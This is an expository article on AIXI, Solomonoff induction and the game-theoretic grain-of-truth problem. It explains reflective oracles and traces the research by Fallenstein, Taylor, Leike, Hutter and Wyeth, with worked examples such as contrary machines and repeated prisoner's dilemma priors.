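# Reflective oracles and the grain-of-truth problem in universal artificial intelligence

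## What is AIXI, and why can it not model an agent as powerful as itself?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings except that some computer program could generate them. It weighs every such program against its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a standard of comparison. The theory around it, called universal artificial intelligence, consists largely of theorems about what such an agent would learn and where it would fail.

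AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but AIXI itself is not a program, so none of its hypotheses matches a world that contains a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, gave the example of a game in which the opponent is another AIXI. They proposed replacing ordinary programs with machines that can query a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines which use the same device. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, then applied the device to an old question in game theory, which is whether agents that learn about one another can hold beliefs that give some probability to what the others will actually do. Both papers address the same obstacle, which comes from the theory of computation.

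### Turing machines, halting and oracles

A Turing machine is the standard idealisation of a computer program: a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine from a description of it, as a laptop runs software, and a probabilistic one can also toss fair coins. Some machines halt and return an output, while others loop forever. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given machine halts on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can decide this in every case. Most of the obstacles in this subject are variations on the following argument. Suppose a machine H could solve the halting problem. Then someone could write a program that runs H on the program's own code and does the opposite, looping if H answers that it halts and halting if H answers that it loops. H's answer about this program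 would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

An *oracle* is an imaginary black box that answers in one step a question that no Turing machine can settle. A halting oracle, for instance, correctly determines whether any given ordinary machine halts. A machine that can query this oracle can solve problems that ordinary machines cannot, but the oracle doesn't cover machines that use it. Determining whether those machines halt takes a stronger oracle, and so on upwards. Logicians call the resulting series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike (2016) worked out where AIXI sits in this hierarchy in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

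Below the level of a halting oracle there are finer grades. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, sort functions by how well a program can approximate them:

- An *estimable* function is one that a program can compute to any precision fixed in advance. The number π is an example: ask for a thousand digits and the program delivers them.
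- A *lower semicomputable* function has estimates that only rise towards the true value. Take the probability that a coin-tossing program ever halts. One can run the program on more and longer sequences of tosses and add up the share on which it has halted. The total never falls and closes in on the answer, but nobody can tell how much is still to come.
- A *limit computable* function has estimates that converge but may rise and fall on the way, again without any signal of how close they are. The ratio of two halting probabilities behaves like this, since each newly halted run can push it in either direction.

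Leike and colleagues compare the program that approximates a limit computable function to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point to get a provisional answer. Limit computability is therefore the weakest grade of computability that still lets a real computer approximate the function.

### Solomonoff induction

AIXI's beliefs come from an older theory of prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The task is to predict the next symbol of a sequence from an unknown source. The hypotheses are all the programs that could be printing the sequence, and each program gets a weight of two to the minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of seeing a string $x$ is then

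$$M(x) \;=\; \sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U$ is a universal Turing machine, $p$ runs over programs in binary code and $|p|$ is the length of $p$. To predict that the symbol $a$ comes next, one divides $M(xa)$ by $M(x)$. Short programs count for more, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, but no program that fits the data drops out of the sum.

$M$ is a *semimeasure* rather than a probability distribution, which means that the probabilities it gives to the one-symbol extensions of a string sum to at most the probability of the string. Some programs print $x$ and then loop forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards any continuation of $x$, so the probabilities of the continuations add up to less than $M(x)$. For example, a machine that tosses a coin, prints 1 on heads and loops on tails gives probability 1/2 to the symbol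 1 and zero to the symbol 0, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability that it prints nothing.

There is a second way to write the same object. Take every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$, give each a positive weight $w(\nu)$, and average:

$$\xi(x) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

This is a *universal mixture*, and with suitable weights it coincides with $M$. A small mixture with half its weight on a fair coin and half on a two-headed coin gives ten heads in a row a probability of just over one half. Since no term in the sum is negative, $\xi(x)\ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$ for every hypothesis $\nu$ and every string $x$. This property is called *dominance*, and it means that, for each hypothesis, the mixture gives every event at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. In the two-coin mixture, this fraction is one half for each coin. A fair coin alone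 does not dominate a coin that lands heads two times in three, because the ratio of their probabilities for a run of $t$ heads is $(3/4)^t$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows.

Most of the appeal of Solomonoff induction follows from dominance. The mixture assigns any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true source assigns it, and that fraction is the source's prior weight, however small. The mixture's predictions therefore converge to the correct ones. For a sequence that a program prints without any randomness, Leike reports that the length of the shortest such program bounds the number of wrong predictions. These guarantees hold only for sources in the hypothesis class.

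### AIXI and its value function

AIXI adds actions. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the rewards scores from a human supervisor. The *history* $h_{<t}$ is the list of all actions and percepts before step $t$. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and an *environment* $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action.

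The hypotheses are now programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts, again with weight $2^{-|p|}$, and their mixture $\xi$ is Solomonoff's mixture with the actions as an extra input. What remains is to say how good a policy is:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\!\left[\;\frac{\gamma_t\, r_t+\gamma_{t+1}\, r_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2}\, r_{t+2}+\cdots}{\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2}+\cdots}\;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right]$$

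The left-hand side is the *value* of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. On the right, $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ is the average over all possible futures when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$, weighted by probability. The discount $\gamma_k$ is the importance of a reward at step $k$. A common choice is $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards 44 or more steps ahead have less than 1% of the total importance. The denominator is the sum of the discounts from step $t$ on, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1.

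AIXI is a policy that maximizes value when the environment is the mixture $\xi$. In effect, it searches an infinite game tree for the action with the highest expected value, averaging over the percepts that might follow and assuming that it acts optimally from then on. If two actions tie, it can take either. If the true environment is one of the hypotheses, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value along the path it actually follows, but its estimates for actions it never tries can remain wrong.

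### Other agents, best responses and equilibria

AIXI treats other agents as part of its environment. A *multi-agent environment*, which game theorists would call a game, takes the actions of several agents and returns a percept to each. An agent's *subjective environment* consists of this game and the other agents' policies. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if the game and the other policies are all computable, a single Turing machine can simulate them together, so the subjective environment is computable too. AIXI can therefore in principle model a chess engine or any other opponent that runs on an ordinary computer.

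A *best response* is a policy with the highest value in the agent's subjective environment. Leike and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma as their running example. In one round of their version, two agents who both cooperate get 3/4 each, two who both defect get 1/4 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection is a best response to a cooperator, since 1 beats 3/4, and also to a defector, since 1/4 beats 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so in a single round both agents defect. An *epsilon-Nash equilibrium* is a weaker condition, under which no agent could gain more than epsilon by changing only its own policy. Mutual cooperation in a single round qualifies if epsilon is 1/4, because an agent that switched to defection alone would gain exactly that much.

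An agent needs correct beliefs about the other agents to compute a best response. If they are also computing best responses, it needs beliefs about agents like itself.

### Why AIXI falls outside its own hypotheses

In the talk that accompanied their 2015 paper, Fallenstein and colleagues traced the problem to how a Solomonoff predictor makes forecasts. The predictor has to work out the next symbol under each hypothesis, but some hypotheses loop forever without producing one. If it simply ran them all and waited, it would never return a forecast, so it needs a halting oracle to identify which ones loop. Its hypotheses are ordinary programs and have no such oracle. They therefore cannot do what the predictor does, and none of them describes a world that contains such a predictor.

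The mixture $M$ is itself lower semicomputable, since one can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each as soon as it has printed $x$. $M$ therefore belongs to the class it averages over, but its forecast $M(xa)/M(x)$ is not lower semicomputable. Leike gives a short proof by Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. It could then be used to build a sequence by repeatedly searching for a continuation after which $M$ gives the symbol $a$ a probability above one half, writing that continuation down, and adding the other symbol $b$. Since a program prints this sequence, $M$ must, by dominance, come to predict it with near certainty. But $M$ gives the next symbol a probability below one half infinitely often, which is a contradiction, so no program can approximate the forecasts from below.

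For AIXI the corresponding argument uses rewards. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then there is a computable environment $\mu$ that runs a copy of that policy alongside the agent. It pays nothing as long as the agent does what the copy does, and from the first deviation onwards it pays 1 at every step. Being computable, $\mu$ has some positive weight $w(\mu)$ in the mixture, perhaps a minute one. Now put AIXI in $\mu$:

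1. AIXI follows its own policy, so it earns nothing, and its estimate of its own value converges to the true figure, zero. At some point the estimate falls below $w(\mu)$.
2. The history still fits $\mu$ perfectly, so AIXI's current belief in $\mu$ is at least as large as the initial weight $w(\mu)$.
3. Under $\mu$, a deviation earns 1 forever. Deviating is therefore worth at least $w(\mu)$, which is more than AIXI expects from its own policy.
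4. AIXI picks the best policy by definition, so it would have to deviate from itself.

The contradiction shows that no program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine defines the weights. It disappears if the environment $\mu$ is as powerful as AIXI and can work out AIXI's choices. AIXI then never earns any reward in $\mu$, although any departure from its policy would bring the maximum reward. Step 2 no longer applies, because $\mu$ is no longer in the class of programs and AIXI gives it no weight.

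Leike shows that a policy whose value stays within a fixed margin of AIXI's is limit computable. The general upper bound for exact AIXI is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, because exact AIXI has to handle ties, and telling whether two values are equal is harder than telling which of two unequal values is larger. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) and the abstract of Leike's thesis both state that exact AIXI is not limit computable. However, the strongest hardness theorem in the thesis concerns the optimal policy in a purpose-built environment, and the lower bound for AIXI itself is weaker. The difference hardly matters for the present problem, since even the near-optimal version is not lower semicomputable, as membership of the class requires.

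### Stronger oracles and contrary programs

Enlarging the hypothesis class does not solve the problem. If the hypotheses are machines with a halting oracle, the class contains a near-optimal version of the original AIXI, because such machines can compute anything that is limit computable. But an AIXI agent that uses this larger class has to predict with machines that may loop despite their oracle, and the oracle does not cover machines that use it. The agent therefore needs a stronger oracle that does cover them, so again no hypothesis in its class can match it. The same problem arises for each stronger halting oracle.

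Fallenstein and colleagues considered an oracle that returns a machine's output, 0 or 1, if there is one, and may return either symbol if the machine loops. This is enough for a predictor, which needs a symbol to put in its forecast but does not need to know whether the machine halts. Because this oracle does not have to decide halting, it might be able to cover machines that use the oracle themselves. If it could, the predictor and its hypotheses would have the same computational power.

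The self-reference trick from the halting problem rules this out as well. By a standard result of computability theory, a machine can obtain its own source code, so it can query the oracle about its own output. If it then prints 0 when the oracle returns 1, and 1 when the oracle returns 0, either answer is wrong. Any answer is allowed for machines that loop, but that doesn't help here because this machine always halts. So no oracle that gives a fixed answer to every query can be right about all the machines that use it. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore let the oracle answer some queries at random.

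According to the talk, one could act like a contrary program against a real predictor by showing it whichever bit it considered less likely. This is common in competitive games. A penalty taker who can work out which way the goalkeeper expects the ball to go will shoot the other way, and an equally able goalkeeper will have allowed for that.

### Equal power and the Cartesian boundary

Critics of AIXI often conflate two complaints. The first is that AIXI cannot represent agents as powerful as itself, and the second is that it stands outside its world. Its value formula treats the agent and the environment as separate systems that exchange only actions and percepts. This assumption is called the *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. Leike, who calls it the dualistic model, considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for agents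 in the real world, where the environment contains the agent and does its computing. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares therefore asks for an agent that can infer from its senses a universe that contains it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) aim to state and prove the usual criticisms of this assumption as theorems.

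Each problem can occur without the other. If two AIXIs in sealed rooms play a game by exchanging moves, the Cartesian boundary describes their situation correctly, but neither can represent the other. A robot alone in a warehouse, running a computable approximation of AIXI, has no rival to model, but a falling crate could crush its processor. Its model of the world cannot represent this, because in that model the environment can affect the agent only by sending it percepts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents inside their worlds, also lists the two problems separately, as the agent's need for models that fit within the world they describe and its need to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change.

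The two problems are easy to confuse because the second contains a case of the first. If an agent is part of its world, that world contains at least one reasoner as powerful as the agent, namely the agent itself. As long as AIXI's hypotheses exclude its equals, they exclude AIXI too, and moving the boundary between agent and environment would not help. Including its equals is therefore necessary for treating the agent as part of its world, but not sufficient. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that shows the difference. Self-AIXI learns a model of its own future actions, and with a reflective oracle, the hypotheses of that model can include its own policy. However, it still treats the policy and the environment as two separate things.

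## What is the grain-of-truth problem, and why did two research groups want it solved?

The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't explain why agents with different beliefs would reach one, and game theorists often assume that they do. In the early 1990s Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that ordinary Bayesian learning can bring agents to equilibrium if each agent's beliefs give nonzero probability to what the others actually do. The grain-of-truth problem is to find beliefs that meet this condition when every agent chooses best responses to beliefs of the same kind.

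### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents who play the same game infinitely many times. Each agent knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's past actions, but does not know the others' payoffs or policies. It starts with a prior over the policies the others might follow, updates this prior by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. In the working-paper version, Kalai and Lehrer say that two agents' beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if each agent assigns positive probability to the policy the other has chosen.

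Under this condition, the agents eventually predict the future of the game accurately, and their play approaches equilibrium. More precisely, for every positive epsilon, after some step the probabilities of future play differ by at most epsilon from those under some epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

The first of the argument's two parts is about prediction. An agent that gives the other agent's true policy a prior weight $w$ predicts with a mixture that dominates this policy, so its forecasts converge to the truth. Dominance also implies that, in a game with two actions, the expected sum of the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities of an action over the whole infinite game is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/w)$. For a prior weight of one in a million, this is about 7. The bound does not specify when the errors will occur, so the theorem does not give a time by which play reaches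 equilibrium.

The second part shows how correct forecasts lead to equilibrium. Each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, which are now nearly correct about what will happen but may still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. For example, an agent may cooperate for years because it fears a retaliation that would never come. Such play still matches a Nash equilibrium, because one can construct policies that produce the same play and respond to any deviation as the deviating agent expected.

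Kalai and Lehrer's condition, *absolute continuity*, is somewhat weaker than a grain of truth. It requires that no agent give probability zero to an event that has positive probability. Suppose an agent believes the other cooperates at every step with some fixed but unknown probability, and considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The other in fact tosses a fair coin each time. The share of cooperation then converges to exactly one half, an event to which the agent's prior gives probability zero, so absolute continuity fails. Yet the agent's forecasts for the next step also converge to one half. Conditions weaker than absolute continuity can therefore be enough for learning, and Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gave the first set that is both necessary and sufficient for Bayesian updating to lead to equilibrium.

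The result also depends on the infinite horizon. In *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, Sandroni and Werlang showed that the same condition does not imply even approximate equilibrium play in games with a long but finite horizon. They call the condition a coordination assumption because it requires each agent's beliefs to fit the other agents' policies before the game begins. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem explains how agents with such beliefs reach equilibrium, but not where the beliefs might come from.

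### A class that contains its own best responses

A prior has to cover some class of policies. If an agent plays a best response to its prior that lies outside this class, another agent with a prior over the same class has given that policy no weight. The problem is therefore to find a class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

Small classes with this property exist. Leike and colleagues give one for an infinitely repeated version of their prisoner's dilemma (3/4 each if both cooperate, 1/4 each if both defect, and 1 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects). Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. The policy $g_t$ cooperates before step $t$ and defects from step $t$ on, but if the other agent defects earlier, $g_t$ defects from the next step on. The policy $g_\infty$, which game theorists call the grim trigger,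 cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects forever. The class consists of $g_1, g_2, g_3, \ldots$ and $g_\infty$.

If an agent knows only that the other's policy is in this class, it knows that once either of them has defected, the other will defect at every later step, whatever the agent does. From then on the agent should always defect too, because defecting earns 1/4 and cooperating earns 0. The agent therefore only has to choose when to defect first, and every choice, including "never", corresponds to a policy in the class. So the class contains a best response to every prior over it.

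The best policy depends on the agent's prior. Putting off defection by one step lowers the agent's current reward by 1/4, because defection earns 1/4 more than cooperation whatever the other does. If the other is still cooperating in the next step, the agent can then defect for a reward of 1 instead of 1/4, a gain of 3/4. After discounting, waiting one step is worthwhile if the agent assigns a probability above $0.25/(0.9\times 0.75)$, or about 37%, to the other cooperating both now and in the next step. Even at a lower probability, a longer wait can be worthwhile.

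Suppose that both agents start with probability 1/2 on $g_\infty$ and divide the other half among $g_1$, $g_2$, $g_3$ and so on as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so forth. Each gives probability 5/8 to the other cooperating in both of the first two steps, so both cooperate. Every step of cooperation rules out one more hypothesis, and after five steps the belief in $g_\infty$ has risen to 32/33. Both agents follow $g_\infty$ and cooperate for ever. If both instead start with 95% on $g_1$, which always defects, and 5% on $g_\infty$, immediate defection is the best response, and they defect for ever. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria of the repeated game. The theorem guarantees that the agents approach some equilibrium, but the priors determine which one, and it may be a bad one for both.

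### What tit-for-tat does to the class

*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first step and then repeats the other agent's previous action. It is about as simple as the policies in the class, but the class loses the property if it is added. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *New paper* (2016), which describes a case that readers can work out with the payoffs above.

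Suppose agent A gives 90% of its prior to $g_1$ and almost all the rest to tit-for-tat. Its best first action is to defect, because the other agent will most likely defect too. If the other agent cooperates in the first step, it is almost certainly playing tit-for-tat and will answer A's defection with a single defection. If A cooperates from then on, it gets 0 once and 3/4 at every later step, for a discounted average of 0.675, compared with 0.25 if it keeps defecting. A's best response is therefore to open with defection and switch to cooperation if the other agent cooperated in the first step. No policy in the enlarged class does this, because the $g_t$ never return to cooperation after a defection and tit-for-tat never opens with defection.

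Now suppose A plays against an agent B, whose prior puts most of its weight on $g_\infty$ and tit-for-tat and a little on every other policy in the class. In the first step, B cooperates and A defects. Since $g_1$ is the only policy in the class that defects in the first step, B becomes certain that A will always defect. But A cooperates in the second step. B had assigned this probability zero, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and B no longer has beliefs to which it can play a best response.

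If A met a copy of itself, neither would have the other's true policy among its hypotheses, but this would do no harm. Both would defect in the first step, conclude that the other is playing $g_1$, and go on defecting. This is exactly the play that $g_1$ would have produced, and each had given $g_1$ a probability of 90%, so absolute continuity holds without a grain of truth. Whether a missing policy does harm thus depends on which agents meet, and a general theory of learning agents cannot assume that it is harmless.

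Adding A's policy to the class would not solve the problem because, according to MIRI, the best response to the larger class is usually another policy outside it, and the same happens with each further addition.

### Classes that are too large or too small

A class containing every policy would include all best responses, but no prior can give positive weight to every policy in so large a class. Even the policies that ignore all percepts and output a fixed infinite sequence drawn from two actions are as numerous as the real numbers. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many policies, that is, to as many as fit on a numbered list, because fewer than ten policies can have a weight above 1/10, fewer than a hundred a weight above 1/100, and so on.

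For any method of forecasting the other agent's actions, even one that doesn't use a list, some policy always takes the action to which the method assigns the lower probability. After $t$ steps, the method has assigned the actual play a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. This probability shrinks to zero, but dominance would require it to stay above a fixed positive number. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in any nontrivial infinite game, the class of all policies has no dominant member.

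They also describe a class at the opposite extreme, which contains only one policy for each agent. If these policies form a Nash equilibrium, each is a best response to the others, so the class has the required property. But it is useless as a model of learning, because the agents know each other's policies from the start.

The natural candidate in between is the class of all policies that a computer program can carry out. It is countable and includes tit-for-tat and the $g_t$. But the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over all programs is generally not computable, for the same reason that AIXI is not. Leike states the problem as finding a large class of policies that contains Bayesian agents with a positive prior over the class. "Large" has no exact meaning, though most readers would accept a class that includes all computable policies. Before 2016 researchers knew only toy examples like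 the grim-trigger class, and impossibility theorems by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young made better examples seem unlikely.

Practical methods avoid the problem by assuming that the other agents' behavior follows fixed rules, which is false when those agents also learn. In *fictitious play*, an agent assumes that its opponent draws actions from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from past frequencies and plays a best response to it. Leike points out that if all the agents converge, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, but they are not guaranteed to converge. Reinforcement learning with several agents has the same difficulty, because standard algorithms assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, while each agent's learning changes the environment for the others.

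### Hutter's question

Hutter brought the problem to universal artificial intelligence in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), which lists it among the unsolved questions about AIXI's optimality. He had earlier analysed a contest between AIXI and a perfect player of a two-person zero-sum game, and he now replaced the perfect player with a second AIXI. Both might well learn the game and improve, he wrote, but AIXI's guarantees do not cover this contest because each AIXI lies outside the other's set of hypotheses.

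Hutter suspected that the difficulty was general. The Bayes-optimal agent for a class of environments seems to fall outside that class in most cases, and perhaps in all. He asked whether any interesting classes contain their own Bayes-optimal agent, whether two AIXIs would converge to optimal play against each other, and whether AIXIs do well among other agents in general. These questions go further than Kalai and Lehrer's theorem because AIXI also has to learn what game it is playing, whereas their agents know the rules and their own payoffs and have to learn only about each other.

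Hutter ranked this question first in importance and third in difficulty among those on his list. He called it the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems, and thought a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel prize or a Turing award. Game theorists might rank it lower, since much of their work takes equilibrium as its starting point. The question was pressing for Hutter's own theory because an agent that is supposed to be optimal in any computable environment should be able to cope with a second agent of the same design.

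### MIRI's route to the same problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, works on the theory of making advanced AI safe. Its researchers wanted to know how an agent could reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and therefore at least one reasoner as powerful as itself.

According to MIRI's announcement, game theory faced the same obstacle. Theorists could model games between a stronger and a weaker agent by giving the stronger one an oracle that answers any question about the weaker. But a halting oracle does not answer questions about agents that use it, so MIRI says theorists had no method for designing agents that do well in complex repeated games against opponents of similar strength.

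MIRI's researchers began with a single reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, while Hutter began with two agents playing a game. Both groups needed a class of hypotheses that includes the agents that reason with it.

### The collaboration and its papers

Jan Leike was Hutter's doctoral student at the Australian National University. His results with Hutter on AIXI's place in the arithmetical hierarchy had made the obstacle precise. He also had ties to MIRI, which he thanks in his thesis acknowledgements for enabling him to run research workshops and for supporting his travel.

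According to a footnote in Leike's thesis, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, both at MIRI, developed reflective oracles from earlier ideas of Paul Christiano, who had worked with others on a logic that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein sketched the proof that a computer can approximate such an oracle in the limit, and Leike developed it. Leike describes the rest of the chapter on the grain-of-truth problem, apart from minor editing, as his own work. This includes the step from the oracle to a class of policies that contains its own best responses.

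The first two papers came from the MIRI side in 2015. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced reflective oracles and applied them to games that agents play only once. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor then extended them to sequences of decisions in their paper on Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues credit *Reflective Oracles* with laying the groundwork for a solution but note that it did not address the grain-of-truth property.

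Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented the solution in 2016 at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Leike's affiliation in the paper is the Australian National University, but MIRI's announcement already describes him as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Hutter was not an author, but he was one of Leike's co-authors on another paper at the same conference. It was about Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. According to MIRI's announcement, that paper showed that agents converge to equilibrium when they do not know the game. Leike's thesis, dated November 2016, contains an expanded version of the solution.

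The next paper appeared nine years later. Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo is the first author, followed by Hutter, Leike and Taylor. Fallenstein is not an author. None of the four lists MIRI as an affiliation. Hutter lists Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, Leike lists the AI company Anthropic, and Taylor lists the Median Group.

The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and on agents that use Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's question was about Bayesian agents in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom helped write the 2016 paper, say that it neither formulated nor proved a solution to that question fully correctly. They supply one, along with more complete proofs of many of the older results. They also extend the oracle to machines with more than two output symbols, which lets them treat actions and percepts as separate types,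 and they apply it to an agent that predicts its own behaviour.

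## What is a reflective oracle, and how can it answer questions about itself?

A reflective oracle compares the probability that a machine outputs 1 with a chosen number, and the machine may query the same oracle. A program can contradict an oracle with fixed answers by querying it about the program's own output and then doing the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability equals the chosen number, or when the machine might never halt and the comparison has no definite result.

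### The query and the two conditions

A query consists of a probabilistic Turing machine $T$, an input $x$ and a rational number $p$ between 0 and 1, the threshold. Roughly, it asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and the oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. $T$ can toss coins and query the oracle itself, so its output may depend on both sources of chance. Write $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ when it runs with the oracle $O$, and $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers the query with 1. Leike and colleagues call the oracle *reflective* if every query satisfies two conditions:

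$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

The oracle must answer 1 if $T$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if $T$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. The second condition refers to the output 0 because $T$ may run forever. If the probability of 0 is above $1-p$, then the probability of 1 is below $p$ even if every endless run counts as a 1. When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

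Suppose a machine tosses two coins and outputs 1 if both land heads, and 0 otherwise. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 1/4 and 0 for every threshold above 1/4. Either answer is allowed only at 1/4. Any machine that is certain to halt also leaves just one threshold open, because its two output probabilities sum to 1. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) specifies that each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, so the same query can return 1 on one call and 0 on the next.

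The input $x$ is usually the sequence so far, and $T$ outputs the next symbol. Fallenstein's earlier version of the oracle, in the forum post *Multibit reflective oracles*, allowed queries about whole strings, because hypotheses in Solomonoff induction produce infinite sequences. A later post, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, pointed out that this is unnecessary, because the oracle already provides the probability of each symbol given the ones before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of any string.

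### Machines that contradict the oracle

Let $C$ be a machine that queries the oracle about its own source code, with threshold 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $r$, then $C$ outputs 0 with probability $r$ and 1 with probability $1-r$.

- If $r$ is below 1/2, $C$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 1, which would make $r$ equal to 1.
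- If $r$ is above 1/2, $C$ outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 0, which would make $r$ equal to 0.
- If $r$ is exactly 1/2, each output has probability 1/2. Neither condition applies, so the oracle may randomize.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin toss. *Reflective Oracles* presents this example as a version of the liar paradox.

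When a machine queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite of the answer, the probability $r$ that the oracle answers 1 depends on the threshold $p$. Suppose $p=1/3$. If $r$ is below 2/3, as with a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-r$, which is above 1/3, so the oracle must always answer 1. If $r$ is above 2/3, the machine outputs 0 with probability $r$, which is above $1-p=2/3$, so the oracle must always answer 0. Both cases contradict the assumed value of $r$, so $r$ must be 2/3, and the machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/3. The same reasoning shows that for every threshold $p$, the oracle answers 1 with probability $1-p$ and the machine outputs 1 with probability $p$.

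The definition permits any answer when the threshold equals the machine's probability of outputting 1. For a contrary machine, however, that probability depends on the oracle's answers, and only one value of $r$ keeps it equal to the threshold. At other thresholds, the oracle's answers about the same machine are definite and correct. When asked whether the machine in the last example outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, the oracle always returns 1, and when asked the same about 0.4, it always returns 0.

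The required probability can be irrational. Consider a machine that asks about itself twice, with threshold 1/2 both times, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. Because the calls are independent, it outputs 0 with probability $r^2$. The argument above now requires $r^2=1/2$, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. If the oracle repeated its first answer instead of drawing a new one, the second question would make no difference and $r$ would be 1/2.

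Some questions have more than one valid answer. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is right. Always answering 0 is also valid, as is choosing the answer with a fair coin. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers about the same machine without any of them being wrong.

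### Completing a machine that may run forever

Now suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Between them, either answer is allowed. The simplest rule is to pick one *cutoff* $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5, then answer 1 for every threshold below $q$ and 0 for every threshold above it.

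The oracle then treats the machine as if it output 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. This is the *completion* of the machine. It assigns the missing probability of 0.2 to the two outputs, which turns the semimeasure into a probability measure. With a cutoff of 0.3, all of the missing probability goes to output 0. With a cutoff of 0.5, it all goes to output 1, and with 0.4 it is divided equally. Ignoring the endless runs and rescaling the rest would give $0.3/0.8=0.375$, which the conditions permit but do not require. Completion never lowers the probability of either output, so a mixture that dominates the completed machine also dominates the original.

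This treatment of endless runs took several attempts. According to Jessica Taylor's summary in *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), the oracle for Fallenstein's first oracle machines returned 0 for any program that did not halt with every possible oracle. That made Solomonoff induction awkward, since a randomly drawn program may well loop. Fallenstein's multibit version instead treated every machine as if it kept producing output, and filled in the missing probabilities arbitrarily. This lets one define a universal prior as a machine that draws a random program and runs it, because the oracle handles the programs that loop.

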